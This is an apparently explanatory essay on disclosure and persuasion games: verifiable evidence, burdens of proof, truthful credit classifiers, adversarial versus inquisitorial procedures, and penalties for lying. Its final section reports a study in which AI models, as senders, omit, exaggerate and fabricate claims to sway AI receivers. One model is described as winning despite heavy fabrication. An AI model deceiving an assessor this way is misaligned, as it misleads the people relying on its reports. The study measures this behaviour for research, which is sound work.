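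The grouping works because it reduces the speaker's choice, even though it is unrelated to the content of the facts. The manufacturer's assessor can use the same idea. If it can read only three of ten results, it can name four tests in advance and certify the product if the manufacturer shows three passes among those four. This raises the share of correct verdicts from 53% to 75%, although the assessor still reads only three results and the manufacturer still chooses which ones.

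An assessor can also raise the standard for evidence that the party has chosen. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), an employer wants to hire an applicant if their average performance in two previous jobs was above one half on a scale from 0 to 1, but has time to check only one job. If the employer lets the applicant choose the job and requires a performance above one half, a quarter of the decisions are wrong. Requiring two thirds reduces this to one sixth, and no other rule does better.

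Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, in problems with a finite number of possible cases and a choice between accepting and rejecting, the assessor never has a reason to break the best rule after seeing the evidence. With the five facts, a speaker shows one fact from each group only if they could not find two in the same group. Such a speaker has only two supportive facts, so the listener is right to reject. The rule that accepts any two facts is also stable, because 16 of the 26 speakers who can satisfy it deserve to win. Announcing the rule is still useful because it lets speakers know which of several stable outcomes to expect.

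### When commitment gains nothing

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015; final version 2017) extends this result to assessors that give graded answers. In its example, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean, who wants it to match the professor's value as closely as possible. Half of professors have no evidence of their value, which is 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30.

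If the dean announces no rule, professors with good news show it and receive 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean pays everyone who shows no evidence the average value of that group, which is 50. Dye's model supports this kind of inference from silence.

Suppose the dean could commit to a salary schedule. To get professors with bad news to reveal it, the dean would have to pay them at least as much as those who show nothing. But they are worth less than those who show nothing, so at least one of the two salaries would differ from what that group is worth. The best schedule pays both groups 50, as before.

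Hart and colleagues prove that this holds whenever four conditions are met:

- Every party wants a higher reward, whatever it knows.
- For any belief the assessor might hold, there is one best reward, and rewards get steadily worse on either side of it.
- A party can always reveal everything it has. If it can pass for a second party, it can also pass for anyone that the second party could pass for.
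- A party that would do equally well by telling the whole truth tells it, and the assessor takes unexpected evidence at face value.

The fourth condition excludes some unhelpful outcomes. If a few professors have both an acceptance letter and a rejection letter, a suspicious dean could assume that anyone who shows an acceptance is hiding a rejection, and pay so little that nobody shows anything. Under the fourth condition, the dean must assume that a professor who unexpectedly shows an acceptance letter has no other letters, so professors who have only an acceptance will show it.

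When the first condition fails, commitment can help. Suppose half the professors have no evidence and a value of 60, and the other half have bad news and a value of 30. Those with bad news now want a salary as close to 50 as possible, perhaps because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. Without commitment, they hide the bad news and everyone gets 45, so every salary is wrong by 15. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad news and 70 for silence, professors with bad news have no reason to hide it, because 30 and 70 are equally far from 50. The dean then overpays the others by 10 but pays those with bad news the right amount.

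The second condition can fail in an ordinary claims dispute. Glazer and Rubinstein give an abstract example that fits an assessor who can pay a claim in full, pay half or refuse it. Suppose that 60% of claimants deserve half and can prove it, while 40% deserve full payment and have no evidence. The assessor scores 1 for a correct payment, −1 for a wrong payment and 0 for a refusal. The best rule is to pay half to anyone who proves that they deserve half and refuse everyone else, which gives an average score of 0.6. Without commitment, the assessor averages only 0.2. But under the best rule, the assessor refuses claimants it knows deserve full payment, which few people would call fair.

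The fourth condition can be impossible to satisfy when there are only two possible verdicts. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, considers an aircraft manufacturer that needs a regulator's approval. Half of designs are bad, and the manufacturer has evidence of a fault in two thirds of the bad ones. The regulator should approve a design only if it has at least a two-thirds chance of being good. If manufacturers hide every fault, a design with no reported fault has a one-half chance of being good, so the regulator rejects it. Manufacturers then gain nothing by hiding faults, and by the fourth condition they report them. A design with no reported fault now has a three-quarters chance of being good, so the regulator should approve it, which gives manufacturers a reason to hide faults again. In the stable outcomes that remain, the regulator rejects every design,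 including the good ones. Commitment would not help here either, since approving every design without a reported fault would be worse than rejecting them all.

Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to remain silent. They argue that courts should allow adverse inferences from a defendant's silence, because a promise to ignore silence cannot improve the verdicts. This follows from their model, but they consider only the accuracy of the verdict and assume that the court draws the inference correctly. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, people often failed to draw the correct inference from silence.

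### Rules that never punish disclosure

A lender with thousands of credit applicants usually trains a statistical classifier on past cases instead of reasoning about each file. There are always some applicants with missing information, and a common way to handle this is to fill each gap with the average. Suppose a lender adds an income score and a repayment score, both with an average of 60, and approves anyone with a total of at least 130.

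| Applicant | Income score | Repayment score | Total with both scores | Total with the repayment score missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 150 | 140 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| C | 80 | none | – | 140 |

Applicant B passes only by withholding the repayment score. The lender then can't distinguish B from C, who has no repayment history. Anyone with a repayment score below 60 gains points by hiding it, because the lender fills blanks with the average of 60. That average came from people who reported their scores, so it is too high for the people who now leave the space blank.

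In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2021), Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues presented three ways to train classifiers that avoid this problem. They call a classifier *truthful* if revealing more never lowers an applicant's score. Formally, if an applicant can turn file x into file x′ by leaving things out, then f(x) ≥ f(x′), where f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

A truthful rule can treat a missing score as better than the worst possible score. The lender could count a missing repayment score as 40 and raise every reported score below 40 to 40. Applicant B would then get 120 with or without the repayment score and have no reason to hide it. Hart's dean does the same by paying 50 to professors with bad news and to those with no news. Krishnaswamy and colleagues show that for every classifier, there is a truthful one that gives each applicant the same result they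 could have obtained by withholding under the original, so a designer loses nothing by considering only truthful rules.

The first method, MINCUT, lists every possible file and labels each one "accept" or "reject" with as few errors as possible. It must never reject a file while accepting a trimmed version of it. Finding these labels is equivalent to a standard problem in computer science, splitting a network in two by removing links with the smallest total weight. MINCUT gives the best possible rule if the designer knows how common each file is. But when files have many features, most possible files never appear in the training data, so the method has little basis for labeling them.

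HILL-CLIMBING combines several simple classifiers. One might use only income, while another uses income and repayment history. Each classifier rejects any application that lacks the information it needs, and an applicant succeeds if any classifier accepts. Supplying more information gives the applicant more chances, so the combination is truthful, meaning that applicants gain nothing by withholding information. The method trains the classifiers one at a time, each on the cases that all the others reject, and repeats this until the errors stop falling.

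The third method, IC-LR, modifies logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to predict an outcome. IC-LR requires every feature and weight to be zero or positive and counts a missing feature as zero, so reporting a feature cannot lower the total. A feature that should count against an applicant, such as the number of missed payments, must first be reversed, for example by counting on-time payments instead.

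Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on credit data from four countries. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time, and deleted 20% of the values at random to represent information that applicants really lacked. They then calculated what each applicant would withhold, assuming applicants knew the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions using all the features, with numerical features sorted into categories.

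| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps with averages, nobody withholds | 80.9 | 65.9 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Filling gaps with averages, applicants withhold | 72.3 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| IC-LR, which gives no reason to withhold | 80.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |

In Poland and Taiwan, the ordinary classifier did no better than random guessing when applicants strategically withheld information. IC-LR was 0.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than that classifier when everyone reported honestly, but 8 to 27 points more accurate when applicants withheld information. MINCUT was close to guessing with this many features, but it did about as well as the other two methods when Krishnaswamy and colleagues used only four features and sorted them into categories.

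With four features and no sorting into categories, filling gaps with averages matched HILL-CLIMBING on the Australian and Polish data even when applicants withheld information. The average values there happened to count against applicants, so hiding information rarely helped them. Designers could check whether this is true of their own system before replacing the averaging method. The experiments also depend on two favourable assumptions: that the training data came from people who had withheld nothing, and that the simulated applicants chose perfectly what to withhold.

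The average accuracy of a truthful rule doesn't show whom the rule harms. In another example from Krishnaswamy and colleagues, a college would ideally accept applicants who scored high on the second of two tests and never took the first. But if it accepts them, it must also accept applicants who scored high on the second test and low on the first, because they could otherwise hide the low score. In this example, the college does best by rejecting both groups, including good applicants who took only the second test. Krishnaswamy and colleagues compare such people to immigrants who cannot get a credit card because they have no credit history. If some groups lack records more often than others, a truthful rule can put them at a disadvantage even when nobody in those groups has hidden anything.

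### Keeping the rule secret

Applicant B knew what to withhold because B knew the rule. Keeping the rule secret to prevent this can backfire on the lender, as Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) find in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*

In their model, applicants arrive one at a time, and each can alter their file in certain ways before submitting it. After each decision, the decision-maker learns the correct answer and can update the rule. Applicants who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different files that applicants could turn into the same submission.

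The first factor arises because applicants keep responding to old rules. If a lender finds that it has been giving the wrong documents too much weight and corrects its rule, qualified applicants will keep submitting what used to work, and the lender will reject them until they forget the old rule. The second factor is what the decision-maker can learn. An applicant who knows that nothing will help has no reason to alter the file, so the decision-maker sees the original and can learn from a mistaken rejection, but an applicant who is guessing at what will help may alter the file anyway, and then the decision-maker can't tell what it originally contained.

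Shao and colleagues assume that at least one of the available rules would classify everyone correctly if applicants responded to it. They also count mistakes in the worst case, so secrecy may do less harm in practice. But an assessor of disputes seldom finds out whether its decisions were right, which makes any rule harder to correct.

Revealing part of the rule can work better than revealing all of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one by giving up something worth three quarters as much as acceptance. This is worthwhile if the applicant knows the imitation will succeed, but not if the applicant thinks it has only an even chance. The decision-maker can create this doubt by truthfully announcing that the rule is one of two, without saying which.

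Doubt about the rule is a weaker deterrent against withholding, because leaving a document out usually carries no penalty. A manufacturer that is unsure of the rule will still hide a failed test if it expects the result to hurt its case more than a gap would. An AI assessor's rule may also be hard to conceal, because a party with access to the same model can try out different selections of its evidence and submit the one that does best. If the rule is truthful, the party will not find a selection that does better than the complete file.

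## Whether opposing parties bring out the truth

In most of the models discussed so far, the assessor hears from one party. A court usually hears from two that want opposite verdicts, and lawyers have long argued that each will expose what the other hides. In game theory, this argument holds under certain conditions, but under others a second party leaves the assessor no better informed, or even worse informed.

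### When an opponent replaces skepticism

Suppose Laura and the insurer both hold the grocery receipts, which show food worth AUD 180, and the only question is how much to pay. If the assessor would award AUD 200 without seeing the receipts, the insurer gains by producing them. If it would award AUD 150, Laura gains by producing them. One of them always has a reason to correct a wrong figure, so the assessor doesn't need to work out why anyone is silent.

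Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined how well opposing parties bring out the truth when they can withhold information but not fake it. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the central result, which is that the truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party wants the assessor to know it and can prove it. Then even an assessor that believes only what it is shown reaches the right answer. The receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, who were not suspicious enough of silence, could have done well if an opposing party had also taken part.

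The condition about what the parties want can fail even between rivals. Two builders bidding to repair a roof disagree about who should get the job, but if the roof is sound, neither wants the owner to find out. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what the parties want and what they could prove may not need competition. An owner who understands the builders' motives can ask for a photograph of the damage and infer that the roof is sound if neither sends one. In some settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and skepticism.

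### Silence on both sides

Opposing parties are less helpful when they may have no proof to show, as in Dye's model. Suppose that either party A or party B is right, with equal probability. A has proof with probability 0.9 if it is right, and B has proof with probability 0.3 if it is right. A party that is wrong never has proof.

Out of 1,000 such disputes, A is right in 500 and can prove it in 450. B is right in the other 500 and can prove it in only 150. That leaves 400 disputes in which neither side produces proof, and A is right in just 50 of them, or 12.5%. In odds, the calculation is

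odds for A after silence = odds before × (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.3)

so silence on both sides divides A's odds by seven. The assessor should rule for B, although B has proved nothing.

Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, builds a theory of the burden of proof on this kind of reasoning. An arbitrator has to set the compensation that one party owes another but cannot verify how much either knows. Shin derives a simple decision rule: the better informed a party is likely to be, the more its failure to prove its case counts against it. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the better-informed party.

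Treating both sides alike is less neutral than it sounds. The table shows the outcomes of the 1,000 disputes under three rules for deciding cases without proof.

| Verdict when neither side has proof | Wrong verdicts | Share of rightful A parties who lose | Share of rightful B parties who lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 350 | 0% | 70% |
| Coin toss | 200 | 5% | 35% |
| For B | 50 | 10% | 0% |

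The coin's result doesn't depend on who the parties are, but using the coin makes a rightful B seven times as likely to lose as a rightful A. It also produces four times as many errors as ruling for B.

The burden of proof doesn't settle every case. If other evidence already gave A a 90% chance of being right, silence would lower the odds to 9 ÷ 7, or a 56% chance, and A should still win. In the Lemon dispute over the dormant card, the company would normally have authentication records for a genuine payment, while a customer can hardly prove they didn't make one. Shin's argument therefore supports the older version of Claude, which counted the missing records against the company.

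A burden rule can also change what the parties submit. In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, Demougin and Fluet (2007) consider a patient who sues a doctor for negligence and often has only basic evidence. If the court will rule against the doctor on that evidence alone, careful doctors produce whatever further evidence they have, so a doctor's silence suggests negligence. If the court will instead rule against the patient, no doctor has a reason to pay to produce more, so silence suggests very little. Each rule leads doctors to behave in a way that justifies it, so a court that reasons perfectly could end up in either pattern. Demougin and Fluet see burden rules as a way to steer everyone toward the better one. They show that a judge can do the same by announcing during the proceedings what the ruling will be if nobody submits more evidence.

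Lawyers can complicate these inferences. *Lawyer Advising in Evidence Disclosure* (Che and Severinov, 2007) presents a model in which legal advice makes no difference to verdicts if lawyers tell their clients to disclose everything favourable and hide the rest, because the judge allows for this. A lawyer who can credibly hold back some favourable evidence as well gains an advantage, because some silent clients then have good evidence and the judge has to read silence more generously. When both sides hire such lawyers, the verdicts get worse. The judge can limit the damage by committing beforehand to a rule that puts the whole burden on one party.

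### An investigator or two advocates

An arbitrator could investigate the dispute instead of listening to the parties. Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares the two approaches and finds that hearing the parties is better, even if the arbitrator's own investigation is on average as informative as what the parties know.

The example of A and B shows how this can happen. Suppose an investigator finds the proof with probability 0.6 whoever is right, which is the average of 0.9 and 0.3. The investigation fails in 400 of 1,000 disputes. Because failure is equally likely whichever party is right, the arbitrator learns nothing from it and gets half of those 400 wrong. Hearing the parties leads to only 50 errors, because A's silence is strong evidence that B is right. Shin traces the advantage to increasing returns on a party's information. In the example,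 raising B's chance of having proof from 0.3 to 0.8 would not change any verdicts, while raising A's from 0.9 to 1 would remove every error. But if A and B each had proof with probability 0.6, the arbitrator would make 200 errors with either method.

Other models are less favourable to the parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model an adversarial court as comparing each side's most favourable piece of evidence, and an ideal investigator as averaging a sample. They find that neither is always better. Which is better depends partly on how the evidence is distributed. If ten measurements come from a range in which every value is equally likely, the midpoint of the highest and lowest has a typical error about a third smaller than the average of all ten. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the midpoint's typical error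 is about a third larger.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) also argues that two advocates with opposite goals search for evidence better than one unbiased investigator. In the model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), there may be evidence for option A, for option B, for both or for neither. A decision-maker who sees evidence for only one option chooses it, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The searchers' pay can depend only on the decision, because nobody can verify how hard they searched or what they found, as a contract would require.

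Suppose each search costs the searcher $100 and succeeds 40% of the time. An investigator who earns a bonus whenever the decision departs from the status quo has a reason to look for evidence for option A. Once they find some, they have a reason to stop, because evidence for option B would restore the status quo and cost them the bonus. A larger bonus gives them more reason to stop, and a bonus for keeping the status quo rewards people who never searched. Two advocates don't have this problem if each earns a bonus only when their own option wins. An advocate who searches wins if they find evidence and the other doesn't, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, so a bonus of $417 just covers the cost of searching. The decision-maker pays an average of $200 for both searches, which equals their cost.

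When searches take time, an advocate whose opponent has already found evidence can no longer win outright and may give up. To keep that advocate searching, the decision-maker has to pay for draws as well as wins. Beniers and colleagues show that letting one advocate finish before the other starts is cheaper, although it either slows the decision or leaves less time for each search. All of these arguments are about motivating advocates, so they are weaker when the assessor can run both searches itself.

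Advocates also need money. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that an adversarial procedure reaches any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But under that procedure each side can investigate only as far as it can afford, which may produce large inequalities, whereas in an inquisitorial procedure the state controls the whole budget.

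### How a second party changes what the first one shows

A party may disclose more or less of its evidence when it knows that someone else will also be heard. Kartik, Lee and Suen show in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that the effect depends on whether disclosing or concealing costs more. In their model, each party may or may not have evidence, which is drawn independently of the other parties' evidence, given the truth. Each party wants the assessor's probability to be either as high or as low as possible.

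The explanation rests on an earlier theorem by the same three economists. When two people disagree about a claim and are waiting for new evidence, each expects the evidence to move the other toward their own view. Suppose a party thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, while the assessor puts it at 40%. Both are waiting for the result of a test that comes back positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result would raise the assessor's estimate to 73%, and a negative one would lower it to 14%. The party thinks a positive result has a 56% chance, so it expects the assessor to end up at 47% on average. The assessor thinks a positive result has only a 44% chance, so it expects its own estimate to stay at 40% on average.

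The table shows a party that wants a high estimate and whose evidence would be barely worth showing if there were no other party. Each payoff is the assessor's estimate minus any cost, and the second party's evidence is as informative as the test above.

| | No cost | Disclosing costs 0.2 | Concealing costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the party's evidence proves | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Assessor's estimate after silence | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
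| Payoff from disclosing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Payoff from silence, alone | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Payoff from silence, with a second party | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

When there is no cost, the party and the assessor agree at this point, so the party doesn't expect the other side's evidence to shift the assessor in either direction. The party therefore discloses what it would have disclosed alone, and the assessor gains whatever the other side adds.

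When a party loses something by disclosing evidence, it discloses only evidence that is better for it than the estimate the assessor would form if the party stayed silent. A party with such evidence expects the other party's evidence to raise that estimate, which makes silence more attractive, so it discloses less. When a party loses something by concealing evidence, it conceals only evidence that is worse for it than the assessor suspects. It then expects the other party's evidence to lower the estimate, so it discloses more. Both effects are the same whether the other party is an ally or an opponent, because they depend on that party's information and not its motive.

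Kartik and colleagues construct a case in which an opponent makes the assessor worse off. The claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each party has evidence with probability 0.8. The evidence is conclusive 30% of the time, and otherwise it points the right way 70% of the time. A party's payoff is the probability the assessor gives to its side, minus 0.36 if it discloses evidence. A party on its own discloses both conclusive and weaker favourable evidence, since disclosing the weaker kind gives it 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, compared with 0.31 for silence. When an opposing party joins, both disclose only conclusive evidence, and the assessor's expected squared error rises from 0.186 to 0.190. If the deduction for disclosing is 0.38 instead, the opponent may disclose nothing. The first party then discloses its weaker favourable evidence again, which helps the assessor.

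The increase of 0.004 is small, and the three economists chose the numbers to produce it. But the example still refutes the claim that hearing the other side can never hurt. The economists expect disclosure costs to matter most in litigation, where lawyers have to find, review and redact documents. They expect concealment costs to matter most where the law requires disclosure, as it does from prosecutors. If they are right, adding parties is safest where hiding evidence is already risky.

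### When both parties may hold the same document

Laura's receipts and the inspector's report are separate pieces of evidence, but sometimes both parties have the same document, such as a recording of a phone call. Kartik and colleagues prove that each of two opposed parties then shows less than it would alone, even when disclosure is free. Suppose a seller says nothing about a product's quality, and a rival might be hiding a good test result. The assessor has to allow for that possibility, and so judges the seller's silence less harshly.

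Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a surprising result by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee that, in this kind of setting, the assessor may learn most from parties that share an extreme bias. For example, suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party has a 50% chance of holding the document that proves it. With one seller, who wants a high estimate, the assessor's average squared error is 0.057. Adding an opponent who wants a low estimate reduces the error to 0.042, but adding a second seller instead reduces it to 0.037.

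When the parties are opposed, the assessor's estimate of quality after silence, meaning that neither party shows a document, is 0.5. Only one party is willing to show any given document, so it appears half the time. With two allies, the estimate after silence is one third. Either ally would show a document that proves quality is higher than that, so such a document appears 75% of the time, and silence becomes a much stronger sign of poor quality.

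### When parties choose what to investigate

Gentzkow and Kamenica study parties that decide which tests to run and cannot hide the results, as in Bayesian persuasion. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it has more than a 50% chance of being highly effective for them. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or reveal nothing.

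If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients, because the cautious half buy neither drug. If both reveal everything, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, because patients who learn that the first company's drug won't work for them switch to the rival's. Each company therefore does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. If the two acted together, they would reveal everything, so in this case competition keeps the information from patients.

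The outcome changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each would then want to expose the other, and patients could learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition on the tests available to the parties. Whatever the others are doing, each party must be able to produce alone every more informative result that all of them could produce together. If this holds, competition never leaves the assessor with less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want; otherwise, it does for some preferences.

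The model assumes that tests are free, that parties start with no private knowledge and that they all choose at the same time. If parties move in turn, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking a damaging reply. Still, the condition suggests asking in any dispute whether each side can examine the other's claims. Laura can't search the insurer's files, for example, although the insurer can send an inspector to her kitchen.

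### When parties can lie at a price

Some statements fall between hard evidence and free talk because a party can falsify them, but only with some effort or risk. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two opposed parties who both know the truth and can misreport it, where bigger lies take more effort or risk. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) turned a version of this into a laboratory game. A computer draws a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker guesses whether it is positive or negative. One sender gains 800 points if the guess is "positive", and the other gains 800 if it is "negative". A sender loses about 8.3 points for each unit by which their report differs from the truth, so a lie of 96 units uses up the whole gain.

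In principle, the decision-maker can always be right by guessing "positive" only if the first sender reports at least 96. A sender who has seen a negative number would have to lie by more than 96 units to reach that level, which isn't worthwhile, but one who has seen a positive number can gain by exaggerating. The decision-maker therefore learns whether the number is positive, even though about half of the reports are false.

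Vaccari shows that, with two senders, such outcomes depend on the decision-maker holding odd beliefs. When a report departs from the expected pattern, the decision-maker must conclude that a sender acted against its own interest. With more sensible beliefs, the senders sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate, and the decision-maker learns only part of what they know. If the senders are evenly matched, the decision-maker does best to follow the more extreme of two conflicting reports. Otherwise, the burden of proof depends on how much each sender wants to win and how easily it can lie. With the numbers in the laboratory game, the decision-maker would be right 62% of the time.

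### Competing senders in the laboratory

Albertazzi and colleagues ran the game online with 192 students from the University of Trento. Each student kept one role for 30 rounds, in groups that changed every round, and saw the true number and everyone's payoffs afterwards. In some sessions only one sender could report, and in others both could.

| | One sender | Two opposed senders |
|---|---|---|
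| Correct guesses, most informative equilibrium | 100% | 100% |
| Correct guesses, less informative equilibrium | 53% | 62% |
| Correct guesses by the students | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Truthful reports by the students | 56.5% | 49.2% |

Adding a second sender did not significantly improve the decision-makers' guesses. When both senders pointed the same way, the decision-makers followed them about 98% of the time. When the reports conflicted, they guessed "negative" 51% of the time, and Albertazzi and colleagues thought the decision-makers were largely disregarding both reports. In the most informative equilibrium, neither sender misstates whether the number is positive or negative, so these conflicts should not arise. The two senders together spent about twice as much on lying as a single sender did, and the three players' combined earnings were lower.

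Competition helped more in an experiment where senders could not lie. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, told players that a ball came from a box with three red and seven blue ones. The first sender earned money if the receiver guessed red, and chose between a perfect detector, no detector and a noisy one that identified every red ball but also reported 20% of blue balls as red. Everyone saw the sender's choice and the detector's report. A sender alone does best with the noisy detector, because the receiver then guesses red 44% of the time, compared with 30% under the perfect detector, and is right 86% of the time.

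In other sessions, a second sender who wanted the receiver to guess blue saw the first result and could respond with a detector biased the other way. If everyone plays well, the first sender's success rate with the noisy detector drops from 44% to 24%. The perfect detector still gives 30%, so the first sender should switch to it and the receiver should always guess correctly.

With two senders, receivers got significantly more information than with one, but far less than all of it. Most of the improvement came from the information the second sender added. First senders used the noisy detector less than before, but it was still their most common choice. Using it didn't lower their earnings, because second senders and receivers made enough mistakes that first senders earned the same with the noisy detector as with the perfect one.

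Players came closer to the theory in *Information Gatekeepers* (Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey), where two adversaries pay for public evidence to sway a decision-maker. About 15% of their choices were mistakes, and they bought too much evidence far more often than too little. The model also predicts that when evidence becomes more expensive for one adversary, that side collects less and the other collects more. A difference in costs therefore skews the evidence through both sides' choices, which matters for the tests of unequal advocates before AI judges described later.

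Results from other experiments are mixed. Among those that Albertazzi and colleagues review, a second expert did not improve decisions in two experiments where experts could say anything about a single quantity, but did in one that involved several quantities at once. In a market experiment by Agranov and colleagues, competition made sellers lie more often and buyers trust them more. Sheth's experiment came closest to the setting of Milgrom and Roberts, since senders could withhold information but not lie. Competition increased disclosure and receivers' earnings, though some information stayed hidden. According to Wu and Ye's account of that experiment, competition had little effect on how receivers interpreted silence.

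## Checking, cross-examination and penalties for concealment

An assessor that doubts Laura's claim can do more than read the file. It could ask the shop to confirm a purchase, question Laura about the freezer, order the insurer to produce the inspector's report, or penalise whichever side it catches lying. These powers also change what the parties submit, sometimes for the worse.

### When a lie stops paying

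Suppose Laura lost food worth AUD 150 and is considering a claim for 250. Let g be what the lie gains if nobody checks it, in this case AUD 100. Let q be the probability of a check, and let F be what the lie costs Laura if a check exposes it. On average, the lie brings in

(1 − q)g − qF

and it doesn't pay when

F > g(1 − q) ÷ q

If the assessor checks one claim in five, q is 0.2 and the penalty must exceed four times the gain (AUD 400), rising to nine times the gain if it checks one in ten.

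Rearranging the condition to q > g ÷ (g + F) shows how much checking a given penalty requires. If the only penalty is that the insurer refuses the whole claim, Laura stands to lose the AUD 150 that was really due, so the assessor has to check more than 40% of claims. A customer whose food all survived has nothing to lose, so F is zero and lying is profitable unless a check is certain. Refusing dishonest claims therefore deters people who exaggerate a real loss better than people who invent one.

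Real checks miss some lies. If a check exposes only 80% of them, the effective q falls from 0.2 to 0.16 and the penalty must exceed 5.25 times the gain. Checks can also contradict an honest claim by mistake, and a larger penalty then does more harm to the person who told the truth. The assessor also has to keep checking after the lies have stopped, or people will have reason to lie again. It should commit to a rate of checking in advance, because checks that find only true claims look like a waste of money.

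The condition applies only to statements that a check could show to be false. Nobody can now establish how full Laura's freezer was, so q is zero for that statement and no penalty deters a lie about it. Omissions also escape the penalty, because they leave no statement to check. Penalties for lying therefore encourage a party with a weak case to make claims that can't be checked and to leave facts out.

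### AI models with a few checks to spend

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how AI models behave under these conditions. In its game, MixTalk, one model, the sender, knows the true values of 12 or 24 attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. Another model, the receiver, can check half of them. The attributes describe a job applicant, a medical insurance claim or a used car. In the insurance version, for example, the receiver can check how complete the clinical documents are but not how badly the patient needs the treatment.

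The sender chooses which attributes to mention and what values to claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. Each claim carries a small penalty. The receiver can then make two to four checks in the smaller games and three to eight in the larger ones, though some checks are unreliable. It then estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out. The receiver gains points for accuracy and loses points for each check. The sender's goal is to get accurate estimates of some attributes and high estimates of others. The sender loses all its persuasion points for that game if a fully reliable check contradicts any of its claims.

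The study measures behaviour in several ways, with more weight on the attributes that matter more to the score:

- *Omission* is the weight of the attributes that the sender leaves out.
- *Fabrication* is how far the sender's claims about checkable attributes are from the truth, and *exaggeration* is the same for uncheckable ones.
- *Skepticism* is the weight of the claims that the receiver doesn't accept, and *paranoia* counts only the true ones among them.
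- *Pessimism* is how far the receiver's estimates of omitted attributes fall below the average it would have expected before the game.

Five models played both roles, and each pairing played 90 games at each size. The table shows the results for games with 24 attributes.

| Model | Score as sender | Omission | Exaggeration | Score as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
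| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers, and vice versa. Kimi was among the best senders and did badly as a receiver, while Gemini was the reverse. The pattern depends on four of the five models, since GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. All five receivers were about equally accurate, and their scores differed almost entirely because some spent more on checks, so the pattern doesn't mean that persuasive models are easy to fool. An operator who cares about correct verdicts and can afford the checks would have little reason to prefer one of these models over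 another.

The receivers drew only weak conclusions from silence. In the larger games, senders left out at least half of the attributes by weight, yet Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini had pessimism scores between −0.02 and 0.00, meaning that on average they treated the missing attributes as ordinary. In the smaller games, all five receivers were slightly more pessimistic, with scores from 0.03 to 0.10. Some leniency is reasonable here, because a sender may leave out an attribute to save the cost of claiming it. But the result resembles that of the experiments by Jin and colleagues, in which people were also too generous in judging what senders left out.

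Receivers were more willing to doubt what senders did say. GPT-5 mini was so cautious that it rejected many true claims, and its paranoia score of 0.22 in both sizes of game was the highest of the five models. GPT-4.1 mini, which paid for the most checks, had the lowest scores, at 0.05 and 0.07.

The penalty did not stop every model from lying about checkable facts. In the smaller games, Kimi fabricated and exaggerated a great deal and still had the highest score of any sender. In the larger games, receivers caught its fabrications more often, and Grok overtook it. No two models in these games were each other's best opponents, so the best choice of receiver depended on which model wrote the submissions.

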